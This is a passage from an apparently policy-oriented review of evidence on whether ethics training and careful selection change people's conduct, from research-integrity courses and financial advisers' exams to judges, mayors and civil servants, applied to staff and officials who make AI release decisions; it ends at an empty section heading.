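A randomised trial in Botswana shows that an evaluator can easily see an effect that random assignment does not confirm. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, taught research ethics to 71 people, mainly university staff, researchers and members of ethics committees. Everyone had two seminars, three months apart, with online lessons in between. The organisers also emailed a randomly chosen half of the participants one case a week for six weeks and commented on each person's answers.

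Average scores on a 40-question test rose from 28.0 to 30.3, an effect size of about 0.5. The organisers assigned some people six extra cases, but as a group they did no better than people who received none. The 19 people who completed all six answered 3.2 more questions correctly than everyone else, after adjustment for their earlier scores, but this was probably a selection effect, because people who finish extra work tend to be more diligent to begin with.

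Only 41 people came back for the second seminar and the test, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared two versions of the course, one with cases and one without, so it cannot show whether the seminars were useful.

A trial with practising researchers gave a similar result. In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce tolerance of conduct that falls short of fraud, such as changing a study's design to please a funder. They randomly assigned 201 scientists to one of two writing tasks, each taking three to five minutes. One group wrote about how they modelled integrity in their own work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The control group wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong.

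All the scientists then rated 15 questionable practices on scales from 1 to 7. Those who had written about their own integrity were slightly more willing to engage in the practices (an average of 2.83 compared with 2.63) and rated excuses for them somewhat higher (2.71 compared with 2.34), but both differences could easily be chance. Bruton and colleagues suggested that thinking about one's own good standards might make it easier to rationalise bad behaviour, but they formed this idea after seeing the results.

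This should not count as a failed ethics course, because participants wrote for only a few minutes. Both groups also wrote about ethics, so either task might have helped compared with no task at all. The scientists who took part, out of about 2,800 invited, may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

*Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research* (2010), an earlier study in *Academic Medicine*, examined how existing courses affected ethical decision-making and concluded that they might be harmful. Possible reasons were that students learned to avoid ethical problems instead of dealing with them, became overconfident about handling them, or came to think too highly of their own ethics. The study left these explanations for later research to test and did not show that overconfidence had caused any harm.

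Several courses have raised participants' confidence. *Building capacity in translational research ethics among early-stage investigators*, a 2026 report on a pilot course for clinician-researchers, reported that participants became more confident in noticing ethical problems, reasoning about them and acting. Confidence could help someone object to a launch, but it could also lead a trained manager to accept a result that an untrained one would have sent to a specialist. To find out whether skill rises with confidence, evaluators would have to measure confidence and accuracy in the same people.

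### Software developers and computing students

Computing is the profession nearest to AI development. The code of ethics of its largest professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), asks members to avoid harm and put the public good first. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects how people decide. They gave 105 professional software developers and 63 software engineering students 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code when answering, while the others answered without it. They detected no difference between the two groups' decisions.

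This result gives direct reason to doubt that a written statement of principles will change what an AI company's engineers do, and it agrees with the weak results for teaching general norms. However, the experiment tested only brief exposure to the code, and people who had spent weeks applying it to cases might have answered differently. The study was also small. With 168 people split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 on any one question, so it could have missed an effect as large as the average for courses on judgement. It would have been less likely to miss a consistent effect across all 11 problems.

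Universities usually add ethics to computing degrees through short modules in technical courses. A class on machine learning might spend a session on who is harmed when a model makes mistakes. In *The effectiveness of embedded values analysis modules in Computer Science education*, Kopec and colleagues (2023) reported that students' moral attitudes improved after such modules at Northeastern University in Boston, and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems in their careers. Neither finding shows whether they had become better at solving those problems.

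One study compared embedded ethics modules with separate ethics courses for science and engineering students. Students in both formats reported becoming better at seeing other people's perspectives, more confident that they could deal with ethical problems and more willing to act courageously. The separate courses did not improve these attitudes more than the modules did, and neither format improved students' moral judgement or their knowledge of responsible research.

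In an AI company, someone who became more willing to act but no better at judging when to act could help or cause trouble, depending on how good their judgement already was. People whom a programme has selected for technical skill and concern about safety may need only a little more courage. This is speculation, because the students in the comparison rated their own courage on a questionnaire and did not have to contradict a manager or risk losing shares.

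### Weak tests and short follow-up

Much of the uncertainty comes from the tests. Van Loon and colleagues examined 162 articles on education in responsible research, published up to March 2023. Of these, 112 used measures not described as validated, meaning checked to see whether they measure what they claim to. The team then looked closely at 15 measures that dealt with research practice and had at least some supporting evidence, and found that only three had strong evidence.

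None of the 15 tests came with evidence that someone who takes it twice, without learning anything in between, gets a similar score. That makes it hard to tell a real gain from ordinary fluctuation. No one had shown that scores agree with an outside standard either, for example that people who know the rules of citation cite correctly. The tests also leave out much that matters for AI. Most concern authorship, data and publication, and none has a question on protection for whistleblowers or on the use of AI in research.

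Evaluators often test students as soon as a course ends, when they remember most and know which answers the teacher wants. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes a recent course on corporate influence in science that included a later follow-up. Judging from the statistics, about 16 people took part. At the end of the course they knew much more, and their median agreement that they were likely to accept corporate funding had fallen from 3 to 2. By the follow-up the median was back at 3, although a statistical test of individual answers still showed a change from the start. Participants' confidence in dealing with the risks of such funding lasted better.

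Teachers have often evaluated their own courses. Katsarov and colleagues note that courses in the 2009 meta-analysis tended to do better when their evaluators had also taught them. They suggest that expertise may be the reason, since researchers in the field are likely to teach it well. But a teacher who also sets the test can prepare students for it without meaning to, and has a reason to hope for good results.

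Missing control groups and unreported studies probably also inflate the averages. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that studies without a control group overestimate effects, especially on knowledge, as do those with many non-responders. Selective publication seems to make only a small difference, since published effects averaged 0.55 and unpublished ones 0.50. But reviewers can include only the unpublished studies they find, so evaluations that teachers never wrote up because the results were disappointing affect neither figure.

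Good results are also hard to repeat. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two people who had co-written a review complained that some researchers reported the number and length of sessions but not the curriculum or how it was taught. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) recommends keeping the teaching reasonably constant during an evaluation, because otherwise nobody knows which intervention produced the result.

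The same two reviewers found that training against plagiarism worked better than general training in integrity, though not in every study. Several of the plagiarism courses used practical exercises or software that compares students' work with existing texts. Plagiarism has fairly clear rules and a teacher can check for it, whereas a decision about releasing a powerful model lacks clear rules and is hard to check. These findings may therefore apply best to narrow duties in AI companies, such as recording every failed safety test, and least to a chief executive's judgement when the results are ambiguous.

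A safety programme could test this kind of judgement directly. It could give participants an ambiguous report on a model before the course and a different one six months afterwards, and ask what they would recommend and what further evidence they would want. People on a waiting list could do the same exercise. Specialists with differing views on how fast AI should develop could mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. They would mark for missed evidence and faulty reasoning, not for caution. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, the study would need about 144 people in each group. BlueDot could find that many quickly, while ARENA would need five cohorts.

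## Trials and natural experiments that followed real conduct

Most evaluators of ethics courses study only what participants write afterwards. A few researchers have studied behaviour instead, using complaints against financial advisers, students' lunch receipts, judges' rulings and the policies that mayors adopted. None of the training concerned AI, but some of it changed people's behaviour, in a few cases for more than a year.

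### Honesty at work

In the United States, financial representatives who want to sell investment advice have to pass a set of exams. One of these, the Series 66, covers ethics and technical knowledge. Before 2010, 80% of the exam covered rules and ethics, including the duty to put a client's interests before one's own. In 2010, after calls for more technical training, the designers cut that share to 50%. Their reasons were unrelated to how honestly advisers were behaving, so the change is useful as a natural experiment.

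Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed one version of the exam with those who had passed the other. They used records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives who worked at US firms between 2007 and 2017, and compared people with the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

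Misconduct is uncommon, so the absolute difference is small. About 8% of advisers and representatives have misconduct on their records, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020). Assuming their careers have lasted ten years on average so far, about 8 in every 1,000 people commit misconduct each year. A reduction of a quarter would bring this down to 6 in 1,000, so 500 people would have to take the older exam to prevent one case a year. The yearly rate would be lower if careers are longer than ten years, but it could be higher because over a third of advisers with a record are repeat offenders (Egan, Matvos and Seru, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, 2016).

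Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the older exam had affected what advisers considered acceptable, as well as what they knew. To test whether it had only taught people rules they would otherwise have broken by mistake, they looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which people know are wrong without taking an exam. People who had passed the newer exam were more likely to commit these too, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas.

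MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the study, reports that the exam made the most difference to the least experienced advisers, and little or no difference to those who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry. It also reports a smaller effect at firms where misconduct was common. These results are more encouraging for fellowships that recruit people early in their careers than for attempts to change a company by sending its senior managers on a course.

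Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave firms in trouble. When news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, the advisers who had passed that exam were the most likely to leave the bank. Some seem to have left other firms before the public knew anything was wrong. Walsh reports in another MIT Sloan article, *Can ethics be taught?*, that they were 6.5% more likely than others to leave a firm before a major scandal.

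The departures are consistent with the attraction-selection-attrition theory described earlier, in which people who don't fit an organisation tend to leave it. If staff at AI companies behave similarly, a company that starts to cut corners may lose its most careful people first, when their objections would be most useful. Regulators might at least treat a series of such departures as a warning.

Nobody assigned advisers to an exam at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People pass the Series 66 after an average of five years in the industry, and those who qualified later may have been less committed to giving advice, or less careful, for reasons unrelated to the exam questions. Comparing colleagues in the same office removes many such differences, and Kowaleski and colleagues also argue that a change in who chose to qualify does not explain the result. The records come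 mainly from BrokerCheck, a public database of complaints, dismissals, regulatory actions and court cases, so they miss misconduct that no one noticed.

Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025), in *Proud to Belong*, avoided the problem of who took which exam by choosing at random which police officers in Ghana would receive training in ethics and integrity. The trainers tried to revive officers' existing motives for doing the job well and to give the officers a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Twenty months later, the trained officers had better attitudes towards citizens and cheated less in a game played for money.

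In a typical game of this kind, players roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell whether any one player lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a large group that averages 4.5 almost certainly includes some liars. Unlike in a questionnaire, being honest can cost players money. But the game is very different from a traffic stop where the driver offers a bribe, since the sums are usually small and no senior officer expects a share.

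The researchers also had records of filed cases, convictions and fines, but only for some districts. An earlier version of the paper by Harris and colleagues describes these records as consistent with a short-run change in how officers worked. This evidence is weaker than the game result, because a few districts can easily differ by chance. More fines could mean either that officers had stopped taking bribes or that they had become stricter.

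### One class compared with a career in ethics

Researchers can use students' lunch receipts to check whether an ethics class has changed what they do when they aren't thinking about the class. Unlike police officers, who may suspect that researchers are checking on them, students buying lunch probably don't.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020). The students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them.

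The share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. This 14-point difference in opinion was twice the change in purchases. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that students went back to eating more meat during the two months of available data.

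The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She also thought another small influence might reverse it just as easily. Receipts covered only a little over a third of the students and did not show what anyone ate off campus.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence had the largest effect, because some classmates and teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarians, which made the choice seem normal and practical. He thinks the video may have had the next largest effect and argument the smallest, while Cokelet and Singer give reasoning a larger role. If Schwitzgebel is right, the reading list of an AI safety course could matter less than who is in the discussion group, and the course's effect might fade once participants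 join colleagues with different views.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer later tested the video separately in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. All 730 students in three classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The video made no detectable difference to their opinions. Meat purchases fell after the classes, as in the earlier study, while purchases by students who had not taken part stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke and suggests that the video was not essential. But because every student both read the argument and discussed it, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

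In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) examined whether a career spent studying ethics changes how people behave. They surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they compared the answers with observed behaviour.

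The ethicists held stricter views on some issues. About 60% of them thought it was bad to eat meat from mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue, and overall they did not live up to their own standards more consistently. Their behaviour matched their views more closely than the other groups' did on voting, but less closely on giving to charity.

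A survey of 417 German-speaking professors, described by Open Culture (2019), repeated the earlier study and found much the same result, except that ethicists in this survey reported eating less meat.

These studies can't show that studying ethics has no effect, because nobody assigns people at random to become ethicists. People who find moral life difficult may be drawn to the subject, and studying it might then have raised their conduct to an average level. Many of the answers also depended on people reporting honestly about themselves. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat expertise as evidence of good conduct. Someone who can explain every argument about AI risk may be no more willing than a colleague to delay a launch.

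The students' class dealt with one specific choice that they would face within hours, whereas an ethics professor who works on theories of justice may never spend a working day thinking about blood donation.

### Training people who hold power

Henry Manne, a legal scholar who applied economic reasoning to law, founded an economics institute for judges in 1976. Corporations and conservative foundations helped pay for its courses, which lasted two to three weeks. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended, Democrats and Republicans alike, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*.

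In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied how judges ruled before and after they attended. The Intercept (2018) reports that the researchers obtained the full attendance records from George Mason University and matched them to 380,000 federal appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences.

The researchers measured how each judge's rulings changed after the course, and allowed for changes over time among judges in the same region. The study of public service fellowships used a similar approach. Comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would be misleading if conservatives were more eager to attend.

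Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. The judges also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, became more lenient towards companies in competition cases, and imposed more and longer criminal sentences. Their votes on labour and environmental agencies changed suddenly, which is hard to explain by a slow drift in a judge's views.

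The course probably also affected judges who never took it. In an earlier draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who had sat on cases with course graduates used more economic language in their later opinions. Appeals courts assign judges to cases largely at random, so like-minded judges choosing to work together probably doesn't explain the result. This is some evidence that one trained person can influence colleagues, though adopting a colleague's vocabulary is a smaller step than changing a vote.

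Judges chose whether and when to apply. A judge who had recently become interested in economics might have applied for that reason and would have changed even without the course. But the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and usually had more applicants than places. The organisers admitted applicants in the order they applied, so a judge's exact year of attendance depended partly on the queue. The evidence on criminal sentences is weaker than the evidence on appeals because the sentences date from 1992 to 2011, which leaves none from before the course for judges who attended in the 1980s.

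The findings contradict Manne's claim that his institute had only a diffuse influence and no direct effect on how judges decided cases. They are also the best evidence that a short course with outside funding can change important decisions by experienced people who already have authority. A donor who wants to train officials about AI could reasonably be encouraged by this.

Critics can point to the same findings. A privately funded course helped make the courts less friendly to regulators, though no voter or legislature chose that change. Whether someone sees this as better-informed judges or a successful campaign by business depends on whether they think the agencies' rules were wasteful or protected workers, and counting judges' votes cannot settle that disagreement. Similarly, a count of delayed AI models would not show whether an AI course had improved officials' judgement or only made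 them share its donors' worries. Critics have already objected to donors' influence over AI fellows in government.

Researchers in Brazil tried something narrower than the judges' course, which taught a way of thinking, and told mayors about one policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs when they learned them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

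In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to an information session at a national convention of municipalities. A speaker presented evidence that reminder letters increase tax payment, and the officials took home a printed summary. Hjort and colleagues report that being informed about the letters raised the probability that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes the same result as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. Together, the figures imply a rise from about 30% of municipalities to about 40%.

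This is a large effect for one session, and the theory section's formula helps explain it. A mayor already has the authority to adopt such a policy, so *q*, the share of people with influence over the decision, is close to 1. The session raised *v*, the chance of changing the decision, by 0.10. Training 30 mayors would therefore change about three decisions, compared with 0.06 for the 30 congressional staff in the earlier example. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and meet little opposition, and a proposal to delay a company's most valuable product has none of these advantages.

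Two trials in Pakistan tested whether officials could learn more general habits of thought. The participants were deputy ministers at a government training academy. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as senior civil servants. When the pandemic moved teaching online, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly gave some officials *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to telling cause from coincidence in data. The others received *Mindsight*, a self-help book. Each official had to summarise their assigned book and explain how they would use it at work.

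In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood (2022) reports that the officials who had received the statistics book later scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. The value they said they placed on quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations. They also became more responsive to causal evidence, which the researchers studied by asking them to make a policy choice about deworming, the treatment of children for parasites.

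The effect of 1.32 should be treated with caution because it is more than twice the average for the ethics courses in the previous section. People who have just written an essay on why statistics is useful are likely to say that they value statistics, especially at an academy that assesses them. The deworming exercise is more persuasive because the officials had to apply what they had learned to a specific case. But the researchers set up the choice, and the officials did not have to find the money or answer to a minister who preferred another policy.

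In the other Pakistani trial (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, *Altruism in governance*), officials received randomly chosen lessons about altruism. Those taught that empathy is useful became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic. They visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type.

The detail about blood types suggests that the officials weren't only trying to look generous, since they responded when their own donation was clearly needed. The same may apply to safety, where a request that one named person check one test result before Friday is harder to leave to someone else than a general appeal to be careful. However, the trial did not follow the officials' policy decisions, and someone who donates more blood may not run a department any differently.

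### What the successful cases share

In most of these studies, the conduct was easy to recognise, came up often and was largely under one person's control.

| People trained | Conduct that changed | How often the choice came up | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | Misconduct | Daily | The adviser |
| Police officers | Cheating in a game | During one test | The officer |
| Students | Buying meat | Most days | The student |
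| Judges | Votes and sentences | Many times a year | One judge for sentences, usually three on appeal |
| Mayors | Adopting reminder letters | Once | The mayor |
| Pakistani officials | Donating blood, volunteering | Occasionally | The official |

Clarity helps because people know when the lesson applies. An adviser about to forge a signature doesn't need to work out whether this is an ethical problem. Personal control helps because someone who has changed their mind can act differently without persuading a committee. In Rest's terms, sensitivity and implementation are easier in these cases, so training has to change only judgement or motivation.

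It is less clear that decisions have to be frequent for training to work. The mayors adopted their policy only once, and the training still worked. Frequency may matter more to researchers, who need many decisions to tell an effect from luck, than to the people they train. If so, training could have changed many rare decisions without anyone being able to show it. The table may also partly reflect researchers' choice to study what they can count.

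Judges are the exception to the rule about clarity. Good lawyers often disagree about cases on appeal, and the course had no obvious right answers to teach. It taught judges to ask questions such as what a rule would cost and how people would respond to it. This came close to the "practice in a professional decision process" that did best in the earlier comparison of ethics programmes. Training can change decisions even when the right answer is unclear, but it is then harder to tell whether the decisions have improved.

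The ethics professors behaved no better than other professors when it came to voting, giving blood and answering emails, even though these are all clear, recurring and personal choices, so those favourable conditions are not enough. The obvious difference from the mayors and students is that they heard about the exact decision that the researchers later observed, whereas the ethicists' work seldom dealt with the choices studied.

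The participants' workplaces also mattered. The exam had less effect on advisers at firms where misconduct was common. Federal judges, by contrast, hold office for life, and no customer or investor can punish them for a ruling, so a trained judge is far freer to act on a new idea than a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales.

### How far decisions about AI resemble these cases

The decision to release a frontier model has few of the features that helped in these cases. The test results may be ambiguous, even a chief executive does not fully control the outcome, and the decision comes up only a few times a year. Delaying a release may also cost a great deal of money, whereas the mayors' letters raised money.

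The exam also had the least effect on advisers who had been in the industry for several years, and chief executives have usually been in theirs much longer. The judges changed despite their experience, but they were free to act on their new views. A court-like setting is easier to find in government than in a company. An official with a secure post at a regulator or testing institute, who must decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough, resembles the judges more closely than any executive does.

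The judges' course also shows that training may not make officials more cautious about AI. It taught judges to notice the costs of regulation, and they became more sceptical of regulators. A course that dwells on competition with China or the benefits of new medicines might make officials less willing to delay a model, even if it includes a good session on safety. To learn which way their course pushes people, organisers would have to measure decisions rather than rely on the syllabus.

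Researchers could hardly detect the effect of training from AI companies' release decisions alone. Suppose ten companies make a total of 40 major release decisions a year, four each. By the same calculation as for near-miss studies, researchers would need about 770 decisions to detect a rise in the share of delayed models from 50% to 60%. That would take about 19 years, and the companies and their models would have changed greatly by then. A training effect as large as the one on Brazilian mayors could therefore exist at AI companies without anyone detecting it.

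Smaller choices inside the companies are much more like the successful cases. A tester decides whether to record a strange result or rerun the test and keep the better result. A reviewer decides whether to approve a report or ask for more evidence. A manager who hears of a problem decides whether to tell the head of safety that day or after the launch meeting. These choices come up often, one person can make each of them, and a company can write down in advance what it expects that person to do.

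For governments, the Brazilian experiment suggests giving officials a finished proposal that they have the power to adopt, such as a standard form for companies to report accidents, as well as a general account of the risks. Timing matters because officials can't use what they learned once they have left the post or their committee has moved on to other work. Hjort and colleagues measured adoption more than a year after the session, so officials can still adopt a good proposal some time later if they keep the summary and stay in the job.

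An AI company could test its training with a design similar to that of the judges' study. If it taught its testing teams in a random order, one each month, researchers could compare each team's records before and after the course with those of teams still waiting. They might measure how many failures the testers recorded, how quickly they told someone with the power to stop a release, and how often later checks confirmed the problem. The last measure matters because a course that made people report everything would produce more and faster reports without improving anyone's judgement. A company with only eight testing teams would struggle to tell an effect from chance, so several companies would probably have to run the same trial and share the results.

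## Studies of selection: choosing people instead of changing them

A programme can increase the number of careful people in influential posts without changing anyone, by finding applicants who are already careful and helping them get those posts. Evaluators subtract this selection effect when they estimate what a programme caused, but an employer may not mind where the carefulness came from. If a company can't tell which applicants would speak up about a worrying test result, a programme that can identify them is useful even if its course teaches nothing.

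How well selection works depends on how accurately selectors judge applicants. Psychologists call this accuracy predictive validity and measure it with *r*, the correlation between applicants' selection scores and their later performance. At *r* = 0 selectors do no better than a lottery, and at *r* = 1 they rank every applicant correctly. To find *r* for safety-mindedness, researchers would need to score applicants for it and later record how each acted when a decision involved a serious risk. No AI programme seems to have published such a comparison, so the nearest evidence concerns ordinary job performance.

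### How well employers predict performance

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, recalculated the results of many earlier reviews of hiring methods. The accuracy of each method varies between jobs and employers, so the last column gives the value that r should exceed in about 90% of settings.

| Method | Average r | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
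|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Even structured interviews leave most of the variation in performance unexplained. A correlation (r) of 0.42 between interview scores and performance means the scores account for about 18% of the variation (0.42 squared).

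For most methods, these estimates are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than psychologists used to believe. An employer sees only how well the people it hired perform, and if all of them scored well on a test, the test looks less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjusted r upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that many applied the adjustment to studies that needed little of it, because the staff had been hired on other grounds and took the test later. Hiring the top half of applicants on one test cuts the spread of scores on that test by 40%, but cuts the spread on a second test, correlated with the first at 0.5, by only 8%. Some specialists think the revision went too far and leaves many estimates with no adjustment at all.

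Integrity tests come closest to measuring character, but estimates of how well they predict job performance conflict. One large meta-analysis implies a correlation of 0.44 and another implies 0.18. Two researchers who examined both in 2012 could not explain the gap, so the table uses the midpoint, 0.31.

AI safety programmes and employers rely heavily on references and on fellowships that double as job trials. Sackett and colleagues had too little information to re-estimate how well either method predicts job performance. An influential 1998 review had estimated the correlation with performance at 0.26 for reference checks and 0.44 for job trials, but Sackett and colleagues lowered most of that review's other figures.

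### How much a programme can gain by choosing

Suppose a fellowship admits the top 3% of its applicants, as some do. If scores follow a bell curve, the people admitted score on average 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected advantage in the quality that the organisers care about is smaller, because the scores predict it imperfectly:

*expected gain = r × average score of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean*

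At r = 0.4 the gain is about 0.9 standard deviations, and at r = 0.1 it is about 0.2. The table also shows the gain at MATS's acceptance rates in 2022 (one third) and 2026 (5.7%).

| Share admitted | Average score | Gain at r = 0.4 | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 5.7% | 2.01 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

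The courses on research integrity described earlier improved judgement by about 0.33 standard deviations after adjustment for missing studies. A programme that admits 3% of applicants can match this without teaching anything if its selectors' ratings correlate with applicants' actual judgement at about r = 0.15. Selection therefore probably does more than teaching for qualities that selectors can test directly, such as programming skill. If the correlation for concern about safety is below 0.15, a good course could do more than selection.

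These gains are relative to the average applicant, but an employer would also have chosen carefully. If a company picking the same share of the same applicants would have achieved an r of 0.3, the programme's r of 0.4 adds only about 0.2 standard deviations. Selecting for several qualities at once also reduces the gain on each. A fellowship that weights two unrelated qualities equally, each measured with an r of 0.4, gains about 0.64 standard deviations on each, instead of the 0.91 it would gain by selecting for one.

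Selection also moves careful people between jobs without increasing their number, which training could in principle do. A government office that hires a careful person may be taking them from a university, or from a company where they were already arguing for caution.

Choosing the most committed applicants has another drawback. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that participants who care less about the mission may be less likely to stay in the field, but that a programme makes more difference when they do stay.

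### Why professed concern may predict little

Asking applicants whether they would give real weight to safety under pressure is much less useful for selection once everyone knows the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 applicants to an AI safety fellowship would do so, and all 30 say yes. If 50 of the other 70 also say yes, admitting only people who say yes raises the share of careful people from 30% to 37.5%. If only 10 of the 70 say yes, the share rises to 75%.

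In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang tested whether hidden measures of honesty work better than open ones. They gave 165 government nurses in the Indian state of Karnataka a version of the dice game described earlier, with 42 rolls each and sweets as the reward. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over two years, so the researchers knew which nurses tended to collect pay for days they hadn't worked. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

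The nurses also answered direct questions, such as whether a business in India can operate without paying bribes. Their answers predicted neither fraudulent absence nor cheating at dice. Hanna and Wang suggest that people can game such explicit questions. An application form that asks why someone cares about AI risk is even more explicit, and any applicant can now have an AI model draft the answer.

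Faking weakens a measure but does not necessarily make it useless. Both meta-analyses of integrity tests used studies of real job applicants, who had a strong incentive to appear honest, and the tests still predicted performance to some extent.

Organisers also cannot assume that an interview identifies concern as well as it identifies competence. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the work of Sackett and colleagues, distinguishes a selection method from the quality it measures. The 0.42 for structured interviews describes how well they predict job performance, and the same interviewer asking about an applicant's values might do much better or much worse.

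Selectors could instead look for sacrifices that applicants made before they knew about the programme, such as reporting a fault that delayed their own project. These are harder to fake, but selecting for them favours older applicants, who have had more chances to make them, and people who were secure enough to take the risk.

### Who applies for government jobs

Selectors can choose only from the people who apply, and pay and working conditions affect who applies. Hanna and Wang also gave the dice game, for money this time, to 669 final-year students in Bangalore. About a third reported totals that an honest player would reach less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who gave less to charity in another game were also more likely to want one. Ability was unrelated to cheating, so choosing the cleverest applicants would not have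 changed the result.

In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to guess the result of a die roll 40 times. The students reported each guess only after seeing the roll, so they could claim to have been right. An honest player is right one time in six, which gives an estimate of how often each student cheated:

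*cheating rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)*

Someone who claims 20 correct guesses out of 40 has an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others.

Barfort and colleagues trace the difference largely to money. Danish private employers pay more than the state, and the students who cared most about pay were less honest and less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity were more honest and more interested. Accounting for both motives reduced the link between honesty and career choice by 30%. When students chose between hypothetical jobs at different salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. In India, an official who wants more money can sometimes take bribes or collect pay while absent, so government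 jobs there may attract the kind of people whom public salaries deter in Denmark.

Both studies asked students what they wanted but did not follow them into jobs. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* (2019) tested 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found more cheating in the countries with more corruption, which fits the contrast between India and Denmark. But *Public sector honesty and corruption*, which uses field evidence from 40 countries, found no overall difference in honesty between public and private workers and no support for the idea that selection explains corruption.

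The Danish result suggests that raising salaries to attract talent could lead a government to hire less public-spirited people. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested this in Mexico by announcing different salaries for public posts at randomly chosen recruitment sites. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, with no sign that they were less motivated to serve the public. A larger share of the people offered a job also accepted it, including in poorer and more remote places that had trouble recruiting. However, the motivation scores came from the exams used for hiring, and a better-paid job gives applicants more reason to make a good impression. This could have hidden a small loss of public spirit.

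Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee ran a related experiment in Zambia, varying the career prospects advertised with a civil service job. According to Hanna and Wang, who describe an early version of the study, changing the information given to potential applicants attracted abler people without making them less public-spirited. The Mexican and Zambian experiments are better evidence on recruitment than the Danish students' hypothetical choices, because people were applying for real jobs. They suggest that a testing institute could advertise a good salary and a real career without filling up with people who don't care about its work.

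Unlike ministries, frontier AI companies can offer shares that gain value when the company releases models quickly. If the Danish pattern holds at these companies, such pay would attract people who care more about money, and those who still apply to a lower-paying government body might be more committed. No one has tested this with AI staff, and the dice game measured honesty rather than concern about dangerous models.

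### How accurately AI fellowships choose

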